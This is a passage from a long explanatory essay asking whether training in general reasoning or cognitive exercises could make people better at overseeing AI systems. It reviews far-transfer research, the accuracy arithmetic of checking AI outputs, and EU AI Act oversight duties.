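# Can Training in General Reasoning Make People Better at Overseeing AI?

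## What is far transfer, and why does it matter for people who supervise AI?

An AI overseer is a person whose job is to check, rate, audit or overrule what an AI system produces or does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, describes a radiologist who works with an AI tool for head scans. The tool highlights regions of a CT scan that look like an acute haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) and gives a probability score. The radiologist looks at the same images and either accepts the finding or overrides it. A missed bleed delays treatment, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary intervention.

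Suppose the hospital has money to make this radiologist better at catching the tool's mistakes. It could pay for a course in logic and statistics, or for memory exercises meant to raise general mental ability. It could also pay for a few hundred practice scans on which the tool went wrong, for further study of radiology, or for better software. The general course is attractive because organisations now use AI in so many fields that separate training for each would be expensive, and all of them could use a single course in careful thinking if it improved every kind of checking. Whether such a course would work depends on what psychologists call transfer of learning, the effect of learning one thing on performance at another.

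### Near and far transfer

Near transfer is improvement on tasks closely related to the one a person trained on. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, give the examples of someone who knows Samsung phones and can soon use an iPhone, and a driver who can manage another model of car. Far transfer is improvement on tasks only loosely related to the trained one. Latin lessons that made a pupil better at mathematics would be an example. For the radiologist, getting better at one hospital's scans by practising on another's is near transfer, and getting better at them by learning chess would be far transfer.

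The standard explanation of why near transfer is common and far transfer is rare dates from 1901. Many teachers then believed that hard subjects strengthened the mind in general, and the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested a version of that belief. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess, until they were much more accurate. They then guessed the areas of other shapes. Only part of the improvement carried over, and all but one person improved more on shapes that resembled the training rectangles. Skill also spread unevenly between neighbouring sizes. One person's typical error was twice as large at 41 square centimetres as at 42, although one such gap proves little with ten guesses at each size.

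Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves another only where the two share identical elements. This common-elements account still allows general lessons to transfer, because an element can be an idea or a habit. A person who has learned what 49 square centimetres looks like as a rectangle can use that picture to judge a triangle. The one exceptional subject had noticed a constant error in the training guesses and kept correcting for it with the new shapes, and that kind of habit applies almost anywhere. Thorndike and Woodworth denied only that practice strengthens a general faculty of "observation" or "attention", which then improves everything the word covers.

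Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged another limit of their 1901 experiments, which measured how well people did a new task but not how fast they learned it. Training might help an overseer become good at a new job in fewer months, even if it makes them no better on the first day.

### How far is a logic course from a code review?

Much of the argument about far transfer comes from the vagueness of the phrase "loosely related." *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) replaced it with nine dimensions on which two tasks can be similar or different. The first three concern the content of the learning and the other six its context. The table applies them to a plausible plan to give programmers a university course in logic so that they will be better at reviewing code written by an AI.

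| Dimension | What it compares | From the logic course to the code review |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | How specific or general the thing learned is | General rules of valid inference, for use on one particular program |
| Performance change | Whether speed, accuracy or approach should improve | The course rewards correct answers; the review also needs a better choice of what to doubt |
| Memory demands | Whether the person must think of the skill unprompted | An exam question points to the rule; nothing in the code does |
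| Knowledge domain | The subject matter | Arguments in words and symbols; software, data formats and user needs |
| Physical context | The place | A lecture hall; an office or a home |
| Temporal context | The time between learning and use | Days before the exam; months or years before the review |
| Functional context | The purpose | A grade; a decision to release the software |
| Social context | Who else takes part | A student alone; a team with deadlines and an AI that supplies confident explanations |
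| Modality | The form of the material | Short written problems; long files, test results and logs |

The plan is far transfer on nearly every row, but some rows count against it more than others. *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, a study of memory lessons for older adults, reports three conditions under which Barnett and Ceci thought transfer most likely: the move is from a deep general principle to a specific task, the two tasks have similar requirements, and the demand on memory is low. The logic course meets the first condition but meets the second only occasionally. Some bugs are errors of inference, such as a condition that fails to cover every case, but a bug may equally come from a wrong belief about what a library function returns, which no rule of logic will reveal. The course does badly on the third condition because the reviewer has to remember, unprompted and in the middle of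 other work, that a rule from an old course applies.

A teacher could shorten the distance between the course and the review by teaching the same rules on real program files, with planted errors and no hints about where they are. The course would then be closer to the review in domain, modality and memory demands. With enough changes of this kind, it would stop being general training and become practice on the oversight task. Many real training programmes probably fall somewhere between these two extremes.

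Barnett and Ceci also concluded that it is "misguided" to look for a single effect size for far transfer. An effect size, written d or g, is the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations, a measure of spread. Sala and Gobet report that chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players on tests of mental ability. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chess player scores higher than about 69% of non-players. The gap alone does not show that chess made anyone cleverer, since clever people may be more likely to take it up.

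To find out whether training caused a gain, researchers need a comparison group. If that group does nothing, the excitement of a new activity can look like a benefit of the training. An active control group instead does another plausible activity, so that its members get as much attention as the trained group and have similar hopes of improving. Sala and Gobet found that the far-transfer gains from music lessons and memory exercises shrank almost to zero when the trained groups were compared with active control groups.

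Sala and Gobet take this as evidence that far transfer rarely occurs at all. Barnett and Ceci reviewed a century of experiments and judged the evidence for transfer substantial under some conditions, but found that nobody had tested some critical conditions. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Sala and Gobet's experimental reviews concern children and young adolescents who practised chess, music or memory tasks, so poor results there don't show whether adults who learn an explicit rule can later apply it to a problem it fits. They do remove any presumption in favour of general training. Someone who proposes such training for overseers needs evidence from studies with a similar kind of lesson, a similar checking task, a similar delay between the two, and no reminder to use the lesson.

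### What overseers do

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervention, and they describe at least three layers. In the real-time layer, a person approves, corrects or stops individual outputs, as the radiologist does. In the systemic layer, someone looks for patterns across many outputs. A clinical safety officer might notice that the scan tool's performance has drifted since the hospital installed it, and a developer might then retrain the model. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. One person can work in more than one layer, but the layers require different knowledge. Judging a single scan requires anatomy, detecting drift requires statistics, and enforcing a contract requires law.

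Rating outputs is another common form of the work. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of student tests. OpenAI's o4-mini model had marked 82 answers, and the experts had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about checking selectively, for example by focusing on borderline grades or the kinds of answer where the AI seemed weak. The workshops involved only four groups of three and did not set out to measure accuracy. But they suggest that overseers need skill in choosing which outputs to check, and a lesson on how to judge an argument gives little help with that.

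Overseers can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. For example, a radiologist might notice a faint bleed, see that the tool has marked nothing, and decide that the bleed must be an artefact. An overseer who doesn't trust the machine with anything will redo all of its work, which defeats the purpose of having it.

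It is hard to reject an AI's wrong answers without also rejecting correct ones. A useful benchmark is the deference baseline, which is the accuracy an overseer would reach by accepting every AI answer unchecked. Suppose an AI tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 950 right. A radiologist who accepts everything is also right 950 times. A second radiologist catches most of the tool's errors, 30 out of 50, but also overturns 40 correct findings and ends with 940 right. The second radiologist has done more work and is less accurate overall.

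In general, let p be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the overseer catches and corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that the overseer wrongly overturns. The overseer's accuracy is then

p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c,

and this exceeds p only if c/w is greater than p/(1 − p). For an AI that is right 95% of the time the ratio must be above 19. For one that is right 99% of the time it must be above 99. An overseer who catches 60% of the errors can afford to overturn about 3% of the correct answers in the first case, and about 0.6% in the second.

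Raw accuracy is not always the right measure. A missed haemorrhage can do far more harm than an unnecessary second look, so a hospital might sensibly keep an overseer whose accuracy is a little below the baseline. But a training course can help people catch more errors and still do no good if it also makes them suspicious of correct answers. A study that reports only caught errors therefore can't show whether the training helped.

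### Why better AI makes the work harder

The same arithmetic is part of why more capable systems are harder to oversee. As errors become rarer, the overseer must tell right outputs from wrong ones more accurately to add anything. Looking for rare errors is also tedious, and Gaube and colleagues point out that people are bad at long stretches of passive monitoring. Current systems are also opaque, and their behaviour can change over time. Some act on their own through many steps or work in groups, where faults may arise from interactions between models. For these systems, Gaube and colleagues write, real-time oversight may be infeasible, and developers may need to build in limits before anyone uses them.

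The AI may also be better at the task than the person checking it. Researchers call the search for workable ways to supervise such systems scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. In a small experiment, people who answered exam and reading questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot did better than the chatbot alone and better than they had done unaided. The chatbot's own score was, in effect, a deference baseline, the score people would have gotten by always accepting its answers. The researchers noted in 2022 that no AI broadly exceeded human abilities. Since then, Anthropic has published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its model Claude wrote largely on its own in 11 days.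 Even with training in logic, very few people could supervise work like that by reading it through.

### What the law expects of overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will soon require organisations that use AI for high-risk purposes to find competent overseers. These purposes include hiring, education and law enforcement, and the Act also counts AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, as high-risk. Three of its articles concern the people who oversee AI.

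Article 14 concerns providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design must enable these people to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which is named in the article. Article 26 concerns deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

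Article 4, on "AI literacy", is broader and applies to AI of every risk level. The Act's consolidated text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The original wording, available in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff.

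In July 2026 the EU weakened that duty through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law requires providers and deployers only to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, not to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers justified the change by saying that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller companies. The amendment removed the standard that providers' and deployers' efforts were supposed to reach. The old text already asked only for a best effort, so *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, somewhat overstates the change when it describes it as one from a duty of result to a duty of effort.

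The amendments delay Articles 14 and 26 but leave their wording unchanged. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, gives the new dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The earlier dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. In December 2026, the radiologist's hospital must therefore meet the softened literacy duty, but not yet the stricter duty to appoint a competent overseer. If the scan tool counts as a high-risk medical device, that stricter duty will not apply for about another twenty months.

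Another amendment could affect the same hospital. Where product-safety law already gives equal protection, the European Commission may limit how far certain articles of the AI Act apply to regulated products, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. It may limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so a medical device maker's design duties under the Act might be reduced, while the hospital would still have its full duty to appoint competent people.

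Neither article specifies what the competence consists of. A hospital could say it had provided training whether it sent its radiologists on a critical thinking course or had them practise on the tool's known failures. AI literacy does not settle the question either, because knowing that AI makes mistakes is different from spotting one, and trials of literacy training are needed to show whether that knowledge leads people to spot mistakes.

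### What overseers need to know

Gaube and colleagues are more definite that the knowledge, skills and motivation of oversight staff should match the particular oversight task. To monitor well, staff need access to the relevant cues, must notice them, and must interpret them correctly. The training they describe is mostly specific. It should direct attention to the cues that matter, and people should get feedback on how past cases turned out. Staff increasingly need technical knowledge of how AI models behave and fail, and judging single outputs requires experts in the subject. General reasoning has one clear connection to this account, through the judgment biases that distort how people interpret what they see.

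Faas and colleagues use an older list of four requirements. An effective overseer has the power to change the outcome, knows enough to recognise a risk, is in control of their own conduct (not exhausted, for example), and intends to do the job properly. Training in reasoning could plausibly improve the second requirement, knowledge, but it cannot give overseers the authority to override a machine or more than 15 seconds to decide.

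Both lists are based on specialists' opinions rather than test results. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis to see whether it helped people describe who was responsible for what. They did not measure whether staff with the recommended skills caught more errors. The preference for specific over general competence fits the common-elements account but needs its own evidence.

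We can now name the hospital's choices more precisely. General training covers cognitive training and reasoning training. Cognitive training is practice on demanding tasks, such as memory exercises or chess, in the hope of raising overall mental ability. Reasoning training teaches explicit rules of thought for use in many fields. Practice on the oversight task means checking real or realistic AI outputs and then finding out which were wrong. Domain expertise is the knowledge that comes from long work in one field, here radiology. Tools such as proof checkers and test suites do part of the checking by a fixed procedure. In AI assistance, another AI system helps the overseer, perhaps by retrieving evidence or criticising the first system's answer, and the overseer then has to decide how far to trust the second system as well.

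## Does exercising general mental abilities improve anything else?

Cognitive training would be the cheapest of these options if it worked, and in 2008 a team of psychologists reported evidence that it could.

In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Susanne Jaeggi, Martin Buschkuehl and their colleagues asked whether exercising working memory would also raise fluid intelligence. Working memory is the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Fluid intelligence is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on prior knowledge, and a typical test of it shows a pattern of abstract shapes with a piece missing. People with good working memories tend to do well on such tests.

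Their exercise was the dual n-back. In an n-back task, a person watches a sequence of items and decides whether each one matches the item n steps earlier, so 3-back is harder than 2-back. The dual version runs two sequences at once, and the program adjusts the difficulty to the player. Four groups practised for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, about 25 minutes a day. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, a later paper on how the two abilities are related, the trained people scored higher on intelligence tests than untrained people, and the difference explained 7% of the variance in scores. Longer training brought larger gains, and the longest course took only about eight hours in total. In a 2008 University of Michigan press release, *Brain-training to improve memory boosts fluid intelligence*, Jaeggi and Buschkuehl suggested that schools might benefit.

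The weak point was that the comparison groups did no training. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* describes an attempt to repeat the result with more safeguards. Young adults did 20 sessions of dual n-back, while a second group did 20 sessions of an attention task and a third did nothing. Both trained groups got much better at their own task and were still better at it six months later, but neither improved on any untrained test. Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2016), in *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults*, tried five weeks of training with 57 people aged 30 to 60 and gave the control group mental speed exercises. They found no improvement in working memory, processing speed or fluid intelligence.

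### Why single studies mislead

Researchers have run hundreds of these experiments and some found gains, so two failures can't settle the matter. But most of the experiments were very small. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of about 20 people per group. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the benefit is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, far more than a few weeks of exercises could plausibly produce. Detecting a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations as reliably would take about 175 people per group. A significant gain in a small study is therefore probably an overestimate, and there may be no gain at all.

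Small studies also create patterns that aren't there. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, retell a demonstration from a textbook by Schmidt and Hunter. A computer simulated 30 studies of whether satisfied workers are more committed to their employers, with an average of 40 people per study and a true correlation of 0.33 in every one. The resulting correlations ran from −0.10 to 0.56, and 19 of the 30 were significant. The computer also assigned the organisations' sizes at random, yet 83% of the studies of large organisations were significant, against 50% for small ones, a difference that a reader could mistake for an effect of size.

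Gobet and Sala think that researchers on cognitive training have for years made the mistake of looking for the ingredient that explains why one programme seems to work and another doesn't, when the difference may be chance.

### A meta-analysis of meta-analyses

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones, which are mostly the large ones. It also estimates how much the true effect varies from study to study, once the variation that chance would produce anyway has been subtracted. A second-order meta-analysis does the same with whole meta-analyses. It asks whether the average for chess in children, say, really differs from the average for memory training in older adults:

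true variance = observed variance − variance expected from sampling error

If the answer is zero or below, nothing is left to explain, and the best estimate for every programme is the overall average.

Sala and colleagues applied this method to 14 meta-analyses with 332 samples and 21,968 participants. For each study, they subtracted the control group's gain from the trained group's gain and divided the result by the spread of scores before training. Four of the meta-analyses measured near transfer, from working-memory exercises to other memory tasks. The average gain was 0.30, or 0.19 with active control groups and a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. The differences between populations were mostly real, with children gaining more than adults. In the uncorrected data, chance accounted for only 0.0028 of the observed variance of 0.0112.

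The other ten meta-analyses measured far transfer to tests of reasoning, language, processing speed or school achievement. The table gives the average effect for each at three stages of strictness, with the number of samples in brackets. Exergames combine mental and physical exercise.

| Training and trainees | All control groups | Active control groups only | Active groups, corrected for publication bias |
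|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, children | 0.13 (25) | 0.01 (15) | 0.01 |
| Working memory, children with learning disabilities | 0.12 (18) | 0.08 (12) | 0.02 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 (44) | 0.09 (27) | −0.01 |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 (32) | −0.02 (16) | 0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 (32) | 0.10 (25) | −0.01 |
| Other video games, adults | 0.15 (16) | 0.03 (6) | 0.00 |
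| Video games, older adults | 0.04 (10) | −0.03 (4) | −0.03 |
| Music, children | 0.19 (36) | 0.03 (18) | −0.02 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 (9) | 0.05 (3) | 0.01 |
| Exergames, older adults | 0.15 (11) | 0.08 (8) | −0.02 |
| **Overall** | **0.12** | **0.04** | **0.00** |

An effect of 0.12 is small. The average trained person outscores about 55% of untrained people, compared with 50% if training had no effect. Two-thirds of that advantage disappears when the control group also does something demanding.

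The zeros in the last column are less certain than they look. To correct for publication bias, Sala and colleagues estimated what a perfectly precise study would have found, or filled in the unfavourable studies that seemed to be missing. These methods often give different estimates. Where the main method gave no clear sign of a benefit, their general rule was to use whichever estimate was closest to zero. This rule could raise an estimate as well as lower it. For action video games, one correction gave −0.43, but they used −0.01 because they assumed that games cannot make people worse at thinking. They acknowledge that the choice is partly arbitrary.

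The main conclusion holds without the rule. When Sala and colleagues pooled all 134 samples that had active control groups, without correcting for publication bias, the average effect was 0.03. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 0.00 to 0.07. At the top of that range, the average trained person would outscore about 53% of untrained people.

Another reasonable worry is that Sala and Gobet co-wrote seven of the ten far-transfer meta-analyses, but other teams' results mostly agree with theirs. One team found that n-back training raised fluid intelligence by 0.24 standard deviations, but Sala and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which the gain disappeared in studies with active controls.

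### Does one programme work where others fail?

The variance between programmes matters as much as the average, because an average near zero could include a few excellent programmes among many useless ones, and a hospital would then only need to find a good one. With all control groups included, the observed variance between the ten far-transfer averages was 0.0013, less than the 0.0024 or so expected by chance if all the programmes were equally effective. These figures give no evidence that music works and chess doesn't, or that memory exercises suit adults better than children.

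The same holds within most of the programmes. In Gobet and Sala's table of the strictest comparisons, eight of the ten have an estimated true variance of zero. The largest estimate is 0.012, for music, which would mean that the true effects of different music courses typically lie about 0.11 standard deviations from their average. That leaves little room for some courses to work much better than the average suggests, though the estimates for chess and for older adults' video games come from only three and four samples, too few to rule out much by themselves.

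Forty-eight researchers defended the field in a 2019 article by Green and colleagues. They argued that "brain training" is not a useful category, since each programme is different and will have its own effects. They also thought that inconsistent methods made studies hard to compare, and they asked for more funding for better studies. Gobet and Sala reply that whether programmes differ in their effects should be tested with data, and that the data show no such differences. They would stop all research on far transfer from cognitive training.

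Gobet and Sala have the stronger argument about the existing programmes. A programme that differs from all of them in some important way could still work, and the average of past results can't rule that out. But anyone selling such a programme to a hospital should have to show a trial of that programme, because the results of earlier ones give no reason for optimism.

### The dispute over control groups

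Much of the case against far transfer depends on active control groups. According to Gobet and Sala, Au and colleagues (2020) compared studies with active and passive control groups and found no meaningful difference in performance. If Au and colleagues are right, there is no reason to set aside the studies with passive control groups, which report larger gains.

Gobet and Sala object that Au and colleagues combined meta-analyses that shared some of the same studies, used none published after 2016, and mixed near with far transfer. Control groups seem to matter little for near transfer, so mixing the two would hide a difference that exists only for far transfer.

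Researchers also disagree about what counts as an active control group. Gobet and Sala think the control activity should be mentally demanding and that participants should expect it to help them. They describe a laboratory in Padua that ran more than ten studies of one memory exercise with older adults and nearly always found medium to large gains, even on distant tasks. Its control groups often filled in questionnaires about their lives. When another study gave the control group a demanding visual search task instead, the memory exercise produced a small gain on similar tasks and none on distant ones.

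Au and colleagues may still be right about some kinds of training. In the table above, the estimate for action video games is slightly higher with active controls than with all controls, and Gobet and Sala accept that they found no placebo effect for video games. But the disagreement matters little, because it is about whether the benefit is tiny or absent. If passive groups count in full, the average far-transfer effect is 0.12 before any correction for publication bias and 0.04 after it. A milder correction of the pooled studies gives 0.07.

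### Do some people benefit?

Perhaps the exercises help only people who really learn them. *Who benefits from brain training?* describes how researchers tested this idea for a 2022 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They reasoned that someone who learns tricks for one set of n-back pictures gains nothing that helps with other tasks, while someone who also improves with new pictures may have gained a more general skill. In two groups totaling over 280 people, those who improved more on the new pictures also improved more on abstract reasoning. The journal asked for a replication with an active control group and a preregistered plan, and the pattern appeared again in over 250 more people. Statistically, near transfer (improvement on the new pictures) "mediated" far transfer (improvement on reasoning). However, some of the groups showed no reliable improvement in reasoning from the training.

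Gobet and Sala had criticised a simpler version of this argument, which relied on the correlation between people's gains on two tasks. Such correlations can arise without any training effect. For example, someone who slept badly before the first test session and well before the second will probably improve on both tasks. The 2022 study is stronger because it randomly assigned people to training or a control group. But the people who improved on the new pictures were not chosen at random. They may have been more motivated, which could have raised their reasoning scores too.

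Gobet and Sala also argue that if the average effect is zero, training can't help some people unless it harms others. That is true if the average is exactly zero, but nobody can measure it that precisely. If one person in ten gained half a standard deviation and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 0.05 standard deviations, which is inside the interval that Sala and colleagues found. The evidence therefore rules out a large group of people who benefit a lot, but not a small one. Nobody has shown how to identify the members of such a group before they train.

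In *Cognitive control training with domain-general response inhibition does not change children’s brains* (2024), Ganesan, Thompson and colleagues tested the mediation idea as part of an unusually careful trial. In the trial, 235 children aged 6 to 13 played computer games for eight weeks. The trained group and the control group had the same story, pictures and schedule, and completed about 17 sessions on average. The games differed only in that, when a stop signal appeared, the trained group had to hold back a response and the control group had to respond quickly.

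The trained children's success rate on a stopping test rose from 56% to 62%, while the control group's went from 56% to 54%, and the trained children were still ahead a year later. But they did no better than the control group in schoolwork, reasoning, decision-making, mental health or creativity, and brain scans showed no significant effect of the training. Children who improved more at stopping did not improve more on anything else. The trained group became slower on other tests of mental control but did not make fewer errors.

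The trained children's average reasoning score rose from about 115 to 122 on an IQ scale in two months, but the control group's also rose, from about 118 to 123. Without the control group, a company could have advertised the seven-point gain as an effect of the training. For both reasoning and schoolwork, Ganesan and colleagues calculated that the data were about six times as probable if the training had no effect as if it had one. For creativity the ratio was only about two to one, so the evidence against an effect is much weaker there. They also note that most of the children came from well-off families and that a longer course might have done more.

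### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Most of the newest studies concern older people, who have the most to gain if training can offset decline. Sutton, Catling and colleagues (2025), in *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, tested Peak, a commercial brain-training app, with 103 healthy adults aged 60 to 84. For three months, one group did a daily workout of about 15 minutes, using six of the app's 48 games. The control group spent the same time on card and board games such as solitaire. The Peak users improved at the games they trained on, but they gained no more than the control group on tests of memory, speed, attention or word-finding. They also had no advantage on a separate n-back test, a measure of near transfer, even though Peak includes games modelled on the n-back.

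Nguyen, Murphy and colleagues (2026) had a more encouraging result in *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training*. They divided 66 healthy older adults into three equal groups for nine hours of training over four weeks. One group exercised only working memory, another also practised switching between tasks and resisting distraction, and the third was an active control group. Afterwards everyone played Virtual Week, a computerised board game that requires players to remember to do things later, such as take medicine at breakfast. The share of daily tasks done on time rose from 44% to 66% with the broad training, from 44% to 62% with the memory training, and from 49% to 51% in the control group.

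Nguyen and colleagues class this as far transfer, and remembering to take medicine is more useful than a high score at n-back. But the transfer may be nearer than that, because people who had practised memory games on a tablet were tested on another computer game that depends on memory. Each group had only 22 people. The control group also reported less improvement in everyday abilities than the trained groups, so the three groups may not have had equal expectations. Neither kind of training improved performance on a standard test of fluid intelligence, where the control group's accuracy rose the most, from 43% to 48%.

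For people who already have mild cognitive impairment, a decline in thinking that falls short of dementia, the evidence is too thin for a firm conclusion. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found only eight suitable trials, with 722 participants, and judged none to be at low risk of bias. The average far-transfer effect straight after training was 0.23, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.81. Without one unusually positive trial, it was 0.00, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.25. These results are consistent with either a small benefit or a small harm.

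### Speed training and dementia

The best recent news about cognitive training comes from the ACTIVE trial, the largest experiment in the field. The Taiwanese health reporter 施 (2026) gives the main figures in *不是運動！研究曝「這訓練」只要5週 能防失智症20年*. Starting in 1998, researchers assigned 2,802 older adults to training in memory, reasoning or processing speed, or to an untrained control group. The courses had up to ten sessions of about an hour over five or six weeks. In the speed course, people learned to pick out details on a screen more and more quickly. Researchers later examined 20 years of insurance records for 2,021 participants. Of those who had speed training followed by booster sessions, 40% had a dementia diagnosis, compared with 49% of the control group.

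*Cognitive processing speed training may have the potential to delay dementia* (Hedrih, 2026) reports this as a 25% lower risk. The two percentages alone would give a reduction of about 18%, so the larger figure presumably also takes into account when people were diagnosed. Memory training, reasoning training, and speed training without boosters did not significantly reduce the risk.

Delaying dementia would be a great benefit, but it is a different outcome from better reasoning. A diagnosis means that a person's abilities have fallen below a certain level, and training could postpone that fall without making a healthy person think better. The reasoning course also did not significantly lower the risk of dementia. In 2022, before this follow-up, Gobet and Sala judged that ACTIVE had produced no compelling evidence of far transfer to mental tests or practical skills.

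The dementia result needs confirmation. Only one of several versions of the training showed a benefit, so the result is more likely to be due to chance, and the control group did no alternative activity. According to Hedrih, the people with the lower risk had completed the speed course before their boosters, and people who finish a course may be healthier than those who drop out.

### Dose, population and outcome

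The courses in these studies were short. Sutton and colleagues cite a 2014 review in which half of the studies gave eight hours and 20 minutes of training or less, and 90% gave under 20 hours. These studies can't tell us what 500 hours would do. But Sala and colleagues point out that even years of schooling seem to raise general ability only modestly, and few employers would pay for 500 hours of n-back training on the chance that it raises it more.

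The studies cover children, adults and older people, but they leave more doubt about working-age adults than the overall average suggests. For memory training in adults with active controls, the uncorrected effect was 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.17. The corrected estimate is −0.01 with a standard error of 0.09, so a true effect of 0.15 is still possible. An effect of that size might be worth having if the training took no time, but it takes hours that a radiologist could spend on practice scans. These results also come from volunteers in psychology experiments and may not apply to professional overseers, depending on what other training is available to them.

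The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of real-world outcomes. Sala and colleagues included only tests of thinking or school achievement, taken immediately after training, so their averages don't measure how well anyone did a job. One of the few comparisons with real performance comes from sport. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (Fransen, 2024), an opinion piece, describes a systematic review of commercial training devices that found only one study with a realistic sporting outcome. In that study, coaches judged that nine footballers who trained with a visual tracking device improved their passing more than seven who did not. Their dribbling and shooting did not improve. Even the passing result is weak evidence, because all 16 players came from one team and knew which group they were in.

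Cognitive training is supposed to improve people's work by improving their general ability, so poor results on reasoning tests also make gains at work less likely. If n-back training doesn't raise general ability, it would have to help someone find an error in a scan in some other way. This argument doesn't apply to lessons in statistics or in avoiding biases, which teach explicit rules.

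## Does teaching people how to reason work better?

A lesson in statistics adds a piece of knowledge, whereas memory exercises try to strengthen a mental capacity. A person who learns that small samples are unreliable is no cleverer afterwards, but can apply that idea to a drug trial, a restaurant or a football season. Such transfer is consistent with Thorndike and Woodworth's common-elements account, because very different problems can share a rule.

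People may still learn the rule only as a fact about the coins and dice used to teach it. Or they may understand it well but fail to notice that a problem calls for it unless someone prompts them.

### A rule that people can learn in half an hour

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that larger random samples tend to resemble the population more closely. Their first experiment included 347 adults and high school students from the New Jersey suburbs. One group read four pages about sampling and then watched an experimenter draw gumballs from a glass urn in which 70% were blue and 30% red. Samples of 25 gumballs came closer to the true proportion than samples of four or one. A second group read three everyday problems with worked answers instead of watching the demonstration.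 A third group received both lessons in about 25 minutes.

Everyone then wrote answers to 15 problems where the law applied. In one, a man named Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes a day and concludes that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays. A good answer is that Keith has seen only a handful of plays. People with no lesson used some statistical idea in 42% of their answers, compared with about 55% for people with one lesson and 64% for people with both. Of the answers that used a statistical idea, 54% used it correctly among people with no lesson and 71% among people with both.

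The problems covered three kinds of subject: obvious chance, like the slot machines; things that people can measure, such as repair records for cars; and personal impressions, such as choosing a college after one visit. People were far more likely to think statistically about chance (75% of answers) than about impressions (33%). The most important result for transfer is that the lessons helped about equally with all three, even for people whose worked examples had all concerned measurable things. Once people had seen that statistics applied, they used it about as well on one subject as on another, so most of the difficulty was in noticing that it applied.

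Participants answered the problems straight after the lesson, and their instructions mentioned that the law might help with many of them. A comparison group that learned only a one-sentence definition of the law, with a brief example, did hardly better than people who learned nothing, so merely having the law in mind can't explain the gain. But a lesson followed by a hint may do much more than a lesson alone, and a radiologist at work gets no hint. Fong and colleagues tried to address this in their fourth experiment by testing people with formal training in statistics entirely outside the setting where they had learned it. The training still appeared to help. It was much longer than 25 minutes, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a short lesson would still help after the same change of setting.

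The rules of formal logic seem to be much harder to teach. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards showing A, B, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on the front, there is an even number on the back". Few people find the right answer, which is the A and the 7. Yet when the rule is that any receipt for more than $20 needs a signature on the back, almost everyone can solve the same problem by checking the large receipts and the unsigned ones.

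Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, describe earlier experiments in which neither an intensive session on if-then rules nor a whole university course in logic made people better at logic puzzles, but a brief lesson on obligations did. They argue that people normally reason with looser rules than those of formal logic, such as rules about permissions, causes and samples. People have already partly learned these rules from everyday life, and on this account a lesson works when it improves one of them. If they are right, sending code reviewers on a logic course may not even make them better at logic puzzles, let alone at reviewing code, which is further from what the course teaches.

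### What graduate students learn, and what they don't

If people reason better because they were taught a rule, they should improve only at the kinds of reasoning their education covers. Lehman and colleagues tested this on graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan. They compared first-year and third-year students, and later retested many of the first-years at the start of their third year.

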